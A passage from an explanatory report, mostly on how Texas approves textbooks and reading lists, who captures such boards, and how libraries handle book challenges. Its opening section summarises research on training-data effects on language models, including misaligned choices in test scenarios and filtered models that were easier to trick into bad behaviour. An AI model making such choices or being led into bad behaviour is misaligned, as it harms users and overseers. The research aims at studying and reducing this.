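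The researchers asked each model about each case 30 times and recorded how often it sided with the Court. To measure a corpus's leaning on a case, they searched it for documents about that case and had Llama 3 grade how strongly each one supported the ruling. They then checked whether models tended to support the Court on the same cases as their training data did.

Two versions of the Allen Institute's early OLMo model correlated with the opinions in their training corpus, at 0.63 and 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. These results are the most informative because only these two models in the study are known to have learned from exactly the corpus that the researchers examined. Most models showed no significant correlation with the opinions of the public, Democrats or Republicans. One exception was the larger Llama 3 model, which matched Democratic respondents (0.48)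 about as well as it matched a corpus similar to its own (0.53).

This is suggestive, but it does not show that the corpus caused the leaning. GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed, also matched three of the corpora. Large collections of web text may all lean much the same way, or developers may tune their models towards views that are also common online. The grading adds some doubt too, because Llama 3's grades agreed only fairly well with human grades on a sample of 80 documents (a correlation of 0.68), and any political slant in the model could have affected its grades. The researchers found no significant link with the post-training data, but 32 cases are too few to rule one out.

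### Omission and emphasis

Emphasis in school reading may matter more than removal, although public arguments tend to be about removal. The Chinese reform worked largely by changing how much space textbooks gave each subject. The old politics textbooks used the word "election" twice, and the new ones used it 120 times. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, discarding 9.3% of the data lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points, whereas adding about 1% lowered it by 36. Doing both worked about as well as adding alone.

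That comparison somewhat overstates the effect of emphasis relative to filtering. The team wrote the added documents to fit the test, about 2,800 for each scenario in the main set, while the filter removed anything that mentioned AI. A developer who gave more weight to existing web pages would probably get a smaller effect. Timing also matters. Adding documents only in the last 1% of training gave a final rate of 15.2%, close to the 13.2% from spreading ten times as much material over the whole run.

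Omission seems to work better for removing facts than for removing general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues point to two studies in which developers filtered out toxic text and got models that were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise technical knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing them removes the knowledge. A general tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, can come from almost anywhere in a corpus, and a model may need some bad examples to learn what to avoid. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of experiments.

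If this is right, a campaign to remove a few offensive books from a corpus would do little to change a model's attitudes, while a small, well-aimed addition could do a lot. In these experiments, the model whose behaviour changed most had no documents removed from its training data. Outsiders who looked only at what a developer had filtered out would also find an addition harder to notice.

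## How does a state board decide which textbooks schools use?

About twenty US states, most of them in the South and West, approve textbooks centrally, and the rest leave the choice to school districts. Counts vary because some states publish lists that districts are free to ignore. Central approval spread in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when parents usually paid for schoolbooks. Publishers' agents bribed local officials, and a family that moved to the next town might have to buy a new set. State legislators hoped a single statewide contract would make books cheap and uniform and reduce corruption. In the South, many also wanted to control how the books described the Civil War.

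Texas now has one of the most elaborate systems. Its elected board can bar a textbook or make a work required reading. The board has followed a much more careful procedure for textbooks than it did for its required reading list.

### From rubric to vote

The textbook procedure comes from HB 1605, a 2023 Texas law. The Texas Education Agency's *Instructional Materials Review and Approval (IMRA) Process* (2026) sets out the 58 steps of the version the board approved in January 2026. The agency is the state's education department, and its commissioner answers to the governor. Agency staff do most of the work, while the board's members approve the criteria and vote.

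Staff first draft a rubric, or scoring guide, for judging a book's quality, then revise it after comments from teachers, publishers and the public. Once the board approves the rubric, publishers can write or revise their books to match it.

The agency then invites submissions. If it receives too many, it gives priority first to books the board must review, then to books for recently changed standards, openly licensed lessons and the books with the largest market share. A book that a publisher volunteers comes after all of these, and the publisher may have to resubmit it in a later cycle.

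Board members can add books to the queue by majority vote. According to the Texas State Board of Education's *Report of the State Board of Education* (2026), Julie Pickren persuaded the other members in January 2026 to add a multiplication course and several Fountas and Pinnell reading programs. Kinsey, the chairman, declared a personal, non-financial interest in that item and left the room for it.

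Quality reviewers and suitability reviewers read the books. Agency staff rate the people who apply to be quality reviewers, but board members can change the rankings or veto an applicant. Board members nominate the suitability reviewers. No reviewer may communicate with the publishers during the review.

The reviewers check how much of the state's standards a book covers, how well it scores on the rubric and whether it contains factual errors. To judge suitability, they flag content that state law or board rules forbid and look for content that the board wants included. A book can fail for leaving out content the board wants. Meanwhile, the agency posts the books online with a comment form, and the board holds a public hearing.

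Publishers see the findings before the board votes. They can correct errors and appeal up to a quarter of the quality scores. They can also add content to fill gaps if the book already had at least 75% of the coverage required for approval. The commissioner then recommends a decision on each book. The board votes on a Tuesday as a committee of all its members, and again that Friday as the full board.

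A publisher whose book fails therefore knows the book's scores, the evidence for them and what has to change, while a clinic would learn none of this if its web page failed an AI developer's data filter.

### Approved, rejected or neither

In November 2025 the board voted on 308 programs, most of them covering one subject in one grade. The lists attached to the Texas State Board of Education's *Minutes* (2025) give these results:

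| Decision | Programs | May districts use them? | Extra state money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | about 240 | Yes | Yes |
| No action | 35 | Yes | No |
| Proposed for rejection | 35 | Yes, until the rejection becomes final | No |

Coverage of the standards was important for approval. One Spanish mathematics program covered 98% of them and still fell below the approval threshold. But full coverage did not guarantee quality. A Spanish phonics course for kindergarten covered all the standards but earned only 7 of 182 points for quality.

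The board does not have to follow the scores. It approved seven supplementary mathematics programs from the publisher Carnegie Learning that scored between 53% and 58% for quality, although the commissioner had recommended no action on them. The commissioner also wanted to reject four phonics programs for breaking a state rule on how to teach phonics, but the board voted 12–0 not to reject them.

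Overruling the staff is part of an elected board's job, but the minutes seldom record members' reasons for doing it. Board member Brandon Hall moved to strike the publisher HMH's programs from the approved list, including a reading series that had received full marks for both coverage and quality. The motion failed 3 to 11, and the minutes list how each member voted but give no reasons from either side. The public can read detailed reasons from the reviewers, who only advise the board, but usually sees only how the board members voted.

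Texas gives each school district at least $40 per pupil a year in additional aid to buy materials that the state board has approved, under the law reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Additional State Aid for State-Approved Instructional Materials* (2026). *Tex. Educ. Code § 48.308* adds up to $20 per pupil for printing and shipping openly licensed lessons that the state supplies. Bastrop, a district with about 12,000 pupils, could draw $481,320 for approved materials and $240,660 for printing and shipping in fiscal 2026, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Fiscal Year 2026 Instructional Materials Entitlements*. The commissioner, Mike Morath, estimated that the board controls $324 million a year in new money, a teachers' association reported in Teach the Vote's *SBOE discusses new instructional materials process*.

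A district can still buy a book on which the board took no action, but it has to find the money elsewhere. Until 2025, the board's power over textbooks rested mainly on money. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 100*, passed that year, stops districts from spending their state allotment for teaching materials on books the board has rejected. It also forbids them to adopt or use those books at all, according to the Legislature's *Bill Analysis*.

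The same law requires the board to announce a proposed rejection and ask the publisher for revisions at least 45 days before rejecting a book. In November 2025 the board set a deadline of 6 January 2026 for revisions. Later in January its members, sitting as a committee, voted 11–2 to reject the books of publishers who had sent nothing.

For publishers who did send revisions, the board scheduled a second review for the summer and returned to their books in November 2026, ten months after the deadline. The procedure it approved in January 2026 moves the final vote up to April, which should cut the delay by at least half.

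The board can also reverse a rejection. In February 2026 it voted 13–0 to remove two mathematics courses made by the company Kiddom from the rejected list. One, an algebra course, had scored 87% for quality in the latest review but covered only 41% of the standards, so it remained unapproved, although districts could use it again.

Approval depends on the publisher making the changes it agreed to, and agency staff check that it has. Some publishers had missed changes or introduced new errors while making them, according to the Texas State Board of Education's *June 23, 2026 Committee of the Full Board Item 1* (2026). Under the proposed motion, they had until 31 July to correct these problems, or until the books reached pupils and teachers, whichever came first. After that, the agency could recommend fines or removal from the approved list. State law allows fines only for publishers who knowingly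 break the rules, so an honest mistake is more likely to lead to removal than to a fine.

### The state's own lessons

The agency that runs the reviews also publishes textbooks. It used state money to develop Bluebonnet Learning, a set of reading and mathematics lessons that the board approved in November 2024. The reading lessons drew national attention for their references to the Bible. The Texas Tribune reported that about one in four districts, with some 400,000 pupils, have said they use at least part of them. Because the state owns the lessons, they qualify for both payments, a total of $60 per pupil.

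Fifteen months after the approval, the agency asked for about 4,200 changes. Members postponed a January vote for more time to examine copyright concerns, formatting errors and typos. On 25 February, no member of the public testified, and the board approved the changes by 9 to 6. The item took up nearly 200 pages of the agenda, and the whole meeting, including three other items, lasted 35 minutes, according to the Texas State Board of Education's *Minutes* (2026).

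An agency spokesman, Jake Kobersky, said the 4,200 changes included improvements that teachers had suggested, so not all of them were errors that the reviewers had missed. He said the figure counted every change because the board must approve each one separately. The changes covered more than 2,100 components, or about two per component. Four other publishers that asked for corrections reported a combined 16. Bluebonnet has more components than its competitors, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

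Some of the changes corrected faults in lessons that had passed review and children were already using. Hall, who voted for the corrections, said that mistakes undercut the trust of local school officials. Colin Dempsey, an agency official who helps organise the reviews, said the agency had since added reviewers and hoped to catch errors earlier. Cave cites a projection that the state will spend about $8.4 million to revise and replace the printed books.

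The case also showed that the rules are stricter for private publishers than for the state. A private publisher that fails to correct a book risks losing its place on the approved list, but Dempsey told members that the board's rules specify no accountability measures for errors in the state's own materials. He also advised against having the Bluebonnet developers testify, saying the agency preferred members to deal with the staff who oversee the review.

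Those staff work for the publisher. The agency rates the people who apply to be quality reviewers, trains all the reviewers and hears the appeals, and its commissioner recommends the result. This arrangement can produce a lenient review even if everyone acts in good faith. The state's lessons need more outside scrutiny than a private company's do, but the procedure does not provide it.

### The compulsory reading list

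HB 1605 also required the board to name at least one literary work for each grade (Texas State Board of Education, *June 22, 2026 Committee of the Full Board Item 1*, 2026). Thirteen works would have covered kindergarten through twelfth grade, but the board approved about 200. Sheffield (2026) wrote in *SBOE considering new required reading lists* that the draft would be the first mandate of its kind in the country.

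The board treated the list as a change to the state's standards, so the list did not go through the 58 steps for textbooks. The commissioner proposed works in November 2025, and board members had to approve the list twice, with a month for public comment in between.

The first of those votes was due in January 2026. That week Will Hickman, a Republican member, proposed keeping 127 works on the English-language list, adding 52 and striking 168, more than half of the original list (Texas State Board of Education, 2026). No other member had seen his version before the night he proposed it, according to the teachers' association TCTA (*State Board of Education discusses reading lists, social…*). The board voted 13–1 to postpone the decision.

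The board handled this late amendment well, because everyone had time to read it. The list then passed its preliminary vote in April by 8 to 7, according to Teach the Vote's *SBOE expands state influence over classrooms with book list approval*. The Texas Tribune reported the final vote on 26 June as 9–4 along party lines, with two members absent, but Cave reported it as 9–5.

The board was less careful with the social studies standards it debated that same week, when it briefly deleted the American Revolution from a high school course. A few Republicans tried and failed to block amendments from members who had missed the deadline for submitting them. The board had not enforced that deadline for the elementary and middle school lessons. Enforcing it from the start would have prevented some of the late-night drafting, but enforcing it halfway through would mainly have blocked amendments from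 Democrats, who were the ones proposing changes on the spot.

The board said it had chosen "enduring works that have stood the test of time" and wanted pupils to read literature connected with the history they were studying. A shared list can do that, and it also means a child who changes schools will not read the same novel twice. The Bible passages, which include the stories of Adam and Eve and the Prodigal Son, start with children as young as six. Some critics objected to the religious content, and others asked why the list had to be so much longer than the law required.

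TASB, which represents the state's school boards, noted in its *SBOE Meeting Agenda* (2026) that the legislature has set aside no money for the works. Districts will have to buy them and may also have to train teachers and rewrite their courses. The agency said the cost was difficult to estimate.

The board has more power over reading lists than over textbooks, because a work on the reading list reaches every pupil in its grade, while an approved textbook reaches only the districts that choose it. Yet the board's strongest safeguards are for textbooks, which get a published rubric, trained reviewers and a formal appeal. This is probably because publishers have a commercial interest in challenging a bad score, while nobody has a similar stake in which stories third-graders read.

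### A new majority

In September 2026 the board made its final revisions to the high school history, government and geography standards. A requirement to teach Muslim contributions to algebra and astronomy had been deleted earlier in the year, and members did not restore it, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Students had testified that week that the standards portrayed Islam as violent and would harm them and their classmates.

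Testimony had more effect in November. The commissioner had recommended none of the fine arts materials, but music teachers told members they relied on some of them, and the board approved two sets. Members also argued over how much of the standards a book should have to cover, as Teach the Vote's *SBOE wraps up 2026 with action on instructional materials, mathematics standards* (2026) reported. Publishers facing rejection in this round have until 4 January 2027 to send revisions.

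By then Democrats had won an 8–7 majority on the board in the November election, their first since 1994, according to Cave (2026) in *What the SBOE election results mean for Texas educators*. She expects the Democrats to revisit some of the recent decisions that have not yet taken effect. The reading list, which starts only in 2030, is an obvious candidate. Edison (2026) wrote in *Texas Dems could revisit divisive social studies, reading lessons* that much will depend on who leads the board and how its members agree to operate. Kinsey, a Republican, has considerable influence over the agenda as chairman, and his term in that role runs until April 2028.

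People often criticise state adoption for being slow, and with reason. The board will begin reviewing its mathematics standards in 2027 and expects to adopt new ones in 2028, and publishers can't finish matching books until then. But the delay before the reading list takes effect also gave the list's opponents time to win an election before any child had to read from it. The delay makes things harder for teachers and publishers, who have to decide whether to prepare for a list that may change.

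### How California differs

An election could not change California's state board as directly, because the governor appoints its members. An expert commission of mostly educators oversees textbook reviews and recommends which books the board should approve.

California's legislature has also decided some of the most contentious questions itself. State law requires textbooks to accurately portray the contributions of men and women, of many ethnic groups, and of gay, transgender and disabled people. It bars material that reflects adversely on people because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion. Publishers can read these rules years before submitting a book, and a new board majority cannot drop them. People still disagree about whether an unflattering passage in a history book is accurate or reflects adversely on a group.

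State approval also matters less in California than in Texas. The California board approves textbooks only up to eighth grade, and districts choose their own high school books. Even in the lower grades, districts can buy books the state has not approved, as long as they match the state's academic standards.

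## Who gains control of a textbook board?

The Texas board passed its reading list over Democratic objections, and Democrats won the board from Republicans that November. Neither event was capture, because voters gave each side its power and could take it away again. A rough test for capture is whether a decision would survive if voters knew about it and most of them turned out. Nobody can rerun an election to find out, but it is often possible to tell whether a decision depended on voters being unaware or shut out.

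### Mel and Norma Gabler

Mel and Norma Gabler, the most influential textbook reviewers in Texas, held no office. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Norma Gabler, 84; influenced school textbooks across the nation*, they started in 1961, when their son James had to recite the Gettysburg Address and found two versions in an encyclopedia, one without the words "under God". His parents began checking schoolbooks for errors and found many. They also discovered that Texas had a little-known procedure for citizens to review textbooks, which they used for decades. Mel Gabler described the nonprofit they founded, Educational Research Analysts, as having a conservative Christian mission, according to Education Week's *A National Roundup* (2005).

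Many of the problems the Gablers found were factual errors that voters of any party would want corrected. In 1992 Texas fined publishers almost $1 million for hundreds of errors the Gablers had spotted in 10 American history books. According to one book, President Truman dropped an atomic bomb to end the Korean War.

But the Gablers also insisted that history books call the American invasion of Grenada "a rescue", and they opposed the teaching of evolution. In 1991 Texas planned to require biology books to treat evolution as a major theme. The National Center for Science Education's *Texas Board of Education Honors Mel and Norma Gabler* (1999) says pressure from the Gablers and their allies led to a last-minute change in the requirement, which then asked for evidence of evolution "and other reliable scientific theories, if any".

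It is hard to say whether that revision passes the test, since many Texans in 1991 may have agreed with it. But the Gablers' influence did depend on few other people using the procedure. Publishers also took them more seriously about Grenada because they had been right about Truman. Other conservative groups relied on their reviews, and in 1999 the board passed a resolution honouring their 38 years of "sacrificial service".

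### Who picks the reviewers

The state's official reviewers can have even more influence. In 2013 one reviewer who opposed evolution nearly stopped Texas from adopting a leading high school biology book, according to the Texas Freedom Network's *New State Board of Education Textbook Adoption Rules Are a Modest Step*. The network, which campaigns against the board's religious conservatives, also reported reviewers' complaints that the board's chair, who also rejected evolution, had taken part in the biology panels' work.

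CBS News' *Texas Board Approves Textbook Review Rule Changes* reported that social conservatives often dominated these volunteer panels. In early 2014 the board considered adding a panel of experts who could veto the volunteers' objections. Social conservatives on the board warned of "witch hunts" against innocent volunteers, according to Education Week's *Texas Board Considers Reining In Text Reviewers* (2014). The rules the board passed gave teachers and professors priority for places on the volunteer panels.

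Under the current procedure, reviewers who score a book's quality need teaching experience or a strong knowledge of the subject, but those who judge its suitability need only live in Texas. The suitability reviewers sit in panels of three that must reflect the party balance of the board, so the majority party will normally have two of the three seats.

In January 2026 the members of the Texas State Board of Education, sitting as a committee, voted 11–1 to change how they choose suitability reviewers. Under the Texas Education Agency's marked-up text, each member must now nominate at least 40 people instead of 20, and at least a fifth of those nominees must be fluent in Spanish. If the agency is still short of reviewers in the last two weeks before a review, it makes the final choices in consultation with the board's chair. Several members had said in November that they would seek amendments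 to restore places for educators, according to ATPE's *November 2025 SBOE Recap* (2025). According to the board's minutes, staff recommended no changes to the text after the committee's first vote.

One advantage of openly partisan panels over those of 2013 is that everyone knows whom the reviewers represent. Control of the panels can also shift, because a member who takes office before the annual review starts can replace a predecessor's nominees. The new Democratic majority should therefore benefit from a rule that Republicans wrote. But a party's nominees are poorly placed to restrain that party's own board members.

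### A seat on the board for one meeting

The clearest failure of the test came in November 2024, when the board approved Bluebonnet Learning, the state's own reading and mathematics lessons. Aicha Davis, a Democrat, had resigned from the board on 1 August. The governor, Greg Abbott, left her seat empty for three months. Four days before the general election he gave it to Leslie Recine, a Republican, as The Texas Tribune's *Approval of Texas' Bible-infused curriculum will likely depend on Abbott appointee* (2024) reported. Tiffany Clark, a Democrat, was the only candidate in the election for the seat, so it was already clear that she would win it.

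Recine served for one meeting, where she voted for the lessons and the board approved them by 8 to 7. Clark, who had just received more than 416,000 votes, said she would have voted against them. Three Republicans voted against them, according to The Texas Tribune's *State Board of Education approves Bible-infused curriculum* (2024), and their objections were not mainly about religion. Patricia Hardy doubted that the lessons suited the children's ages or matched the state's standards. Pam Little, who supports teaching biblical values, thought they left pupils too little time to practise reading.

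Abbott acted within his powers, and Texans had elected him too. Clark ran unopposed, so her votes are little evidence of what voters thought of Bluebonnet. The lessons stayed on the approved list after she joined the board, so the appointment may only have brought the approval forward. Even so, one district had elected a representative who opposed the lessons, and the board approved them because it voted before she could take her seat.

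### When the state writes the lessons

Abbott had influence over Bluebonnet before he filled the seat. The Texas Education Agency, whose commissioner answers to him, developed the lessons and ran the review. The agency appointed ten people to an advisory panel to check the lessons for accuracy and bias, and The Texas Tribune found that at least half had a history of faith-based advocacy. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, helped develop the lessons. Its education director then urged the board to approve them, arguing that they had faced a stricter review than competing books. Evelyn Brooks, the third Republican to vote no, said the agency was not a publishing company and that treating it as one was unfair to private firms.

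The foundation may also have helped shape the state's standards. According to Teach the Vote, several board members wrote in April 2026 to object that someone affiliated with the foundation had reportedly been paid to help draft the new social studies standards.

Unlike the Gablers' early work, all this happened in public. The Texas Freedom Network's *What You Need to Know about the Texas State Board of Education's* (2024) reports that more than 12,000 people emailed board members to oppose Bluebonnet. Conservative groups organised to support it. Publicity helps voters later punish board members for a decision, but Clark still had no vote in November.

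### What publishers leave out

Publishers also want to influence the board, mainly so they can sell one book to as many schools as possible. In a 1995 booklet for the state Senate, their Texas lobbyist, Joe Bill Watkins, recommended that Texas make all its districts buy books for a given subject at the same time, Education Week reported. Otherwise, he warned, publishers might write a history book for another state and offer it to Texas only if it happened to fit.

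More often, publishers adapt to whoever might block a sale. The Texas Tribune's *The Textbook Myth* (2010) described how this worked after the board's conservatives kept the feminist writer Betty Friedan out of the history standards. David Anderson, an industry lobbyist and former state curriculum director, said no district would refuse a book because Friedan was missing. A publisher who included her, however, risked annoying a board member. Three large companies dominated the industry at the time, and most of their schoolbooks were written by teams of hired writers who could not object to editors' changes.

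This caution makes a small group's influence hard to see. If a publisher drops a passage before submitting a book, the board never votes on the omission, so voters have no decision to judge.

### Does Texas write everyone's textbooks?

If publishers sell the same book everywhere, a group that controls the Texas board could influence schools in states where it has no voters. Gilbert Sewall, who ran a nonprofit that studied textbooks, told Education Week in 2010 that publishers wanted to use as much of the Texas edition as possible nationwide. Jay Diskey of the Association of American Publishers called this "a bit of an urban myth". He had a reason to play down Texas's influence, since his members had to sell books in states where Texas politics were unpopular. But he also pointed out that campaigners on both sides use the story to raise money, as Columbia Journalism Review's *The Texas school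 board isn't as powerful as you think* (2014) reported.

Publishers adapt textbooks for different states. Academics usually write a national version, which the publisher then changes for states and large districts without consulting the academics, according to KERA News (2020). The New York Times' *Two States. Eight Textbooks. Two American Stories* compared eighth- and eleventh-grade history books in Texas and California and found hundreds of differences, even between editions with the same publisher and credited authors. Only the California editions had whole paragraphs on the practices that kept Black families out of many suburbs. In one chapter on immigration, the Texas edition featured a Border Patrol agent, while the California edition had an excerpt from a novel about a Dominican-American family. Some of the differences may exist because several of the California books were newer.

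The best evidence on how far a state's influence spreads is *Separation of Church and State Curricula?* (Adukia and Harrison, 2026), which analysed 261 third- and fifth-grade textbooks from 1980 to 2022. It found that Texas and California books were much more like each other than like books from conservative Christian publishers. This is consistent with the newspaper's comparison, because the reporters looked for differences in history books for older pupils, while the economists measured the overall content of books for young children, in which many contested topics hardly appear.

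They also looked at what happened when one state changed its standards and the other did not. For each subject, they listed words that were in the new standards but in neither state's old ones, such as "abolitionist" and "pollution", and counted them in the textbooks each state adopted afterwards. The words became more common by 16 per 1,000 words of text in the state with new standards, and by 2.3 per 1,000 in the other. Texas appears to have made the changes, since the researchers observed none in California's standards.

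Texas seems to influence books elsewhere, but far less than it influences its own. The estimates for individual subjects are uncertain, but reading and social studies generally showed some spillover, and science showed none.

Adukia and Harrison attribute the spillover to the cost of making separate editions. If separate editions cost enough, a publisher's national edition will contain at least every topic that at least one state requires and no state bans. A requirement in one state can then add a topic to books across the country, and a ban in a big state can remove one.

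The evidence that one state's bans affect other states' textbooks is weaker. The researchers found no discussion of gay, lesbian or transgender people in California's textbooks until a 2011 state law required it, although California had never banned the subject. Publishers may have left it out to avoid trouble in other states, but they may also have expected trouble in parts of California.

Industry experts predicted that digital editions and shared standards would end whatever influence Texas had. The evidence is better for shared standards than for digital editions. In 2013 California and many other states adopted the same new science standards, and Texas did not. Science books in California and Texas have become less alike over time, and publishers now have a large market for science books that Texas does not control. The two states' social studies books have become more alike, even though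 digital production makes separate editions cheaper and so should have made these books diverge too.

*Columbia Journalism Review* also argued that the board was losing power within Texas, because a 2011 law let districts buy books not on its list. The 2025 ban on using rejected books partly reversed that change.

### Experts have politics too

Giving textbook decisions to professionals, as people who worry about capture often suggest, doesn't necessarily keep politics out of them. California comes close to this arrangement. Every member of the panel that reviewed its history books was an educator, according to The New York Times, but the state board chose them, and a Democratic governor had appointed the board. The panel asked McGraw-Hill to avoid the word "massacre" for Native American attacks on white people in the nineteenth century. The Texas panel, which included a Christian pastor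 and politician as well as educators, asked Pearson to say how many clergymen had signed the Declaration of Independence. Both requests were political, and Californians had even less direct control over their panel than Texans had over theirs.

Parents who organise, read the books and turn up to hearings are doing what citizens should do. The Gablers found errors that professional authors, editors and state reviewers had missed. Some Bluebonnet supporters had an educational argument. Will Hickman said pupils needed to know stories such as the Good Samaritan for "cultural literacy", and a well-informed majority of Texans might agree with him. Opposition from historians or teachers therefore doesn't prove that a board has been captured.

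### What makes control by a few easier

Several features of the Texas system helped small groups get their way, whichever side they were on:

- Few people follow the elections. Clark had no opponent in a heavily Democratic district, and in districts like that a party's primary can decide the seat. Turnout in the May 2026 primary runoffs was low even with a prominent US Senate race on the Republican ballot, according to Teach the Vote.
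- One buyer has a great deal of money to spend. In 2002 Texas had set aside nearly $250 million for social studies books, and publishers made hundreds of changes in the weeks before the vote, Education Week reported. They were responding to complaints from board members, interest groups and individual citizens.
- Officials have wide discretion over who reviews the books. When a board seat is vacant, the chair can even replace that district's nominees for the suitability panels.
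- Important changes can come too late for anyone to check. The agency could revise Bluebonnet until late on the Wednesday before the board's final vote on the Friday.
- No independent body audits the results. Texas had already approved the history books in which the Gablers found hundreds of errors. More than thirty years later, six board members said the 4,200 changes to Bluebonnet pointed to weaknesses in the original review.

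## How do libraries handle demands to remove books, and do they buy more cautiously afterwards?

Disputes over library books usually start after a librarian has bought a book and someone demands its removal, whereas textbook boards debate a book before pupils use it. The American Library Association (ALA), the main professional body for American librarians, recommends a procedure for handling these demands, and many school districts have similar procedures in their rules.

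### The model procedure

The American Library Association's *Reconsideration* guidance tells every library to write its policy before complaints arrive and to get its governing board to approve it. The full procedure has seven parts:

1. The library publishes a selection policy, which states who chooses its books and by what criteria. Officials then can't invent a standard to fit a book they dislike. For the same reason, School Library Connection, a publication for school librarians, advises schools not to revise their rules during a challenge.
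2. Anyone who wants a book removed fills in a form. The American Library Association's *Sample Reconsideration or Statement of Concern Form* asks whether the person has examined the whole work and what they want done about it. Without a form, a phone call to a nervous principal might be enough to make a book disappear.
3. A committee, usually of librarians, teachers and parents, reads the whole book and compares it with the policy. Many good novels for teenagers contain a page that sounds terrible when someone reads it aloud at a meeting.
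4. The book stays on the shelf in the meantime. Otherwise anyone could remove a book for months just by complaining about it.
5. The committee gives its decision in writing, with reasons, so the losing side has something specific to appeal against.
6. The person who complained can appeal to the school board or the library's trustees, which keeps the staff from having the last word over a public collection.
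7. The library then refuses new complaints about the same book for a fixed period, often several years. People can't win by wearing the staff down.

The process is weakest at the appeal, where a board can overrule the committee without reading the book or applying the selection policy, unless its own rules or a court prevent it. Following the procedure also protects boards. A model policy from the NYCLU (2023), the New York branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, cites a 1995 Kansas case in which a federal court treated a district's disregard for its own procedure as important evidence of improper motives.

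Schools often remove books without following the recommended process. PEN America's *The Normalization of Book Banning* (2025) reports that only 4% of the school bans it recorded in 2021–22 had gone through that process. PEN America is a free-expression group that campaigns against removals. It learns of bans mainly from news stories and direct reports, which may miss quiet cases where everyone followed the rules, but 4% is still very low.

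### A penguin book in Escambia County

*And Tango Makes Three*, a picture book by Peter Parnell and Justin Richardson, tells the true story of two male penguins at the Central Park Zoo in New York who hatched an egg and raised the chick. Between 2006 and 2019, librarians at six or more schools in Escambia County, Florida, bought copies.

The fullest account of what happened next is the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Summary Judgment* (2024), written by lawyers for the authors who sued the school board. It gives one side's version, relying on emails, forms and sworn testimony for the events, but its description of people's motives is advocacy.

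In March 2022, Florida banned classroom instruction on sexual orientation and gender identity from kindergarten through third grade. Vicki Baggett, a teacher in the district, later challenged more than 100 library books, starting by emailing board members. The board's chairman, Kevin Adams, told the superintendent to take "quick action". The superintendent asked Baggett to send her titles directly to him, and she sent 33. The board's lawyer objected that this bypassed the procedure for challenges.

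Baggett eventually filled in the form for *Tango*, complaining of an "LGBTQ agenda using penguins". Eleven elementary schools then sent in the views of their library councils, each made up of at least a librarian, two teachers, a parent and another local resident. Eight councils found that the book had value and suited its readers. One pointed out that its school had pupils with two mothers.

A district committee of five read the book, the councils' answers and the policy. It also had comments from 60 people, including 12 school librarians. It voted unanimously to keep the book, and Baggett appealed. She thought the committee had been wrong to judge the book as a whole, because her objection was to the suggestion that the penguins were a couple.

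On 20 February 2023 about a dozen people spoke to the board in favour of *Tango* and four spoke against it. The board then voted 3–2 to remove the book from the district's school libraries. Adams said the authors were aggressively targeting young children. A second member, Fetsko, remembered a kindergarten teacher who had enthralled a class using only the pictures. He liked the part about caring for the egg but not the words describing the penguins as a couple in love, and he did not want children reading the book alone. The third, Williams, said people were still fascinated by two males raising a chick.

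None of the members named a criterion in the selection policy that the book had failed. Under the policy, which the board had revised two months earlier, libraries were to "reflect differing and/or opposing viewpoints". The members did at least explain their votes in public, which the Texas textbook board seldom does.

If no one sat on two panels, about 60 people reviewed the book for the district before the board voted, though it takes only a few minutes to read. By November 2024 the committee had rejected four of Baggett's 36 challenges to books with gay or transgender content, and the board had overruled it each time. Volunteers who see that happen have little reason to read the next book carefully.

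A court later held that the 2022 law Baggett had relied on does not cover library books. But a federal judge ruled for the board on constitutional grounds in September 2025, and the authors appealed, according to Publishers Weekly's *Tango Plaintiffs Plan an Appeal to the 11th Circuit*. In October 2026 the same appeals court, the 11th Circuit, ruled that lawyers can question school board members under oath about removing library books (Waagmeester, 2026, *School board members can be deposed for removing library books*), so board members elsewhere may have to explain their decisions more fully in future.

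### State laws that reverse the default

Under the ALA's procedure, pupils can still borrow a challenged book during the review, so a slow review keeps it available for longer. Florida reversed this for some complaints in a 2023 law, HB 1069. If someone objects that a book is pornographic or describes sexual conduct, the school must withdraw it within five school days. Pupils can't borrow it again until the district resolves the objection, so the book is in effect banned if the district never holds a hearing.

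The law also lets parents read passages from a challenged book aloud at a board meeting. If the board stops a parent because the passage is too explicit, the district has to stop using the book. A single excerpt can therefore decide whether a book stays, which the committee's reading of the whole book was supposed to prevent. In 2024, recognising that a few people were filing a great many objections, Florida's legislators limited residents without a child in the district's schools to one objection a month. In August 2025 a federal court found parts of HB 1069 unconstitutionally vague, Publishers Weekly reported.

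Under Utah's 2024 law, a few school districts can have a book removed statewide. According to PEN America, a book must leave every public school in the state once three districts, or two districts and five charter schools (publicly funded but independently run), have removed it as "objectionable". Utah has 41 districts, so 7% of them can decide for the rest. A small district's removal counts as much as a large one's. The threshold doesn't require districts to decide independently, so a removal copied from another district's list also counts.

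By mid-2025 Utah had removed 18 titles this way, including Judy Blume's *Forever…*, a 1975 novel about a teenage couple, according to PEN America's *The Bills Igniting Book Bans*. South Carolina's state board had prohibited 22. It can prohibit a book on its own initiative or when someone appeals against a district's decision to keep it. Because these lists apply statewide, families can't find the books in the next district's schools either.

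In 2025, Texas passed SB 13, which changed how school libraries handle challenges and how they buy books. According to the Texas Library Association's *SB 13 Implementation*, pupils lose access to a book as soon as someone challenges it. The school board then has 90 days to decide, so a complaint alone can't keep a book away indefinitely, as it can in Florida. If the board keeps the book, nobody can challenge it again for two years. If the board removes it, every classroom library in the district must remove it too.

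A review by people who have read the whole book is optional. The board takes advice from a local library advisory council only if the district has one, and the Texas Education Agency's *Senate Bill 13 Requirements Related to School Library Materials* lets districts decide whether to set one up.

The larger change concerns new books. The Texas Library Association's *SB 13 School Library Acquisition Reconsideration Collection Development* guidance explains that Texas school boards must now post a list of everything their libraries propose to buy or accept as a gift for 30 days, and then approve it. The Texas Legislature also barred libraries from acquiring anything with "indecent content or profane content", on top of earlier bans on sexually explicit and "pervasively vulgar" material. Someone who dislikes a book can now try to stop it before it reaches the shelf. A good argument for posting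 the list is that the public can see what its money is buying. But a librarian who expects trouble over a title can leave it off the list, and the public won't see that decision.

### How many books, and whose complaints?

Two organisations publish the figures that newspapers usually quote, and they count different things.

| | American Library Association | PEN America |
|---|---|---|
| Latest period | 2025 | 2025–26 school year |
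| Places covered | Public, school and academic libraries | Public schools, including classrooms |
| What counts as a ban | Complete removal after a formal or informal challenge | Any removal or restriction because of content, even during a review |
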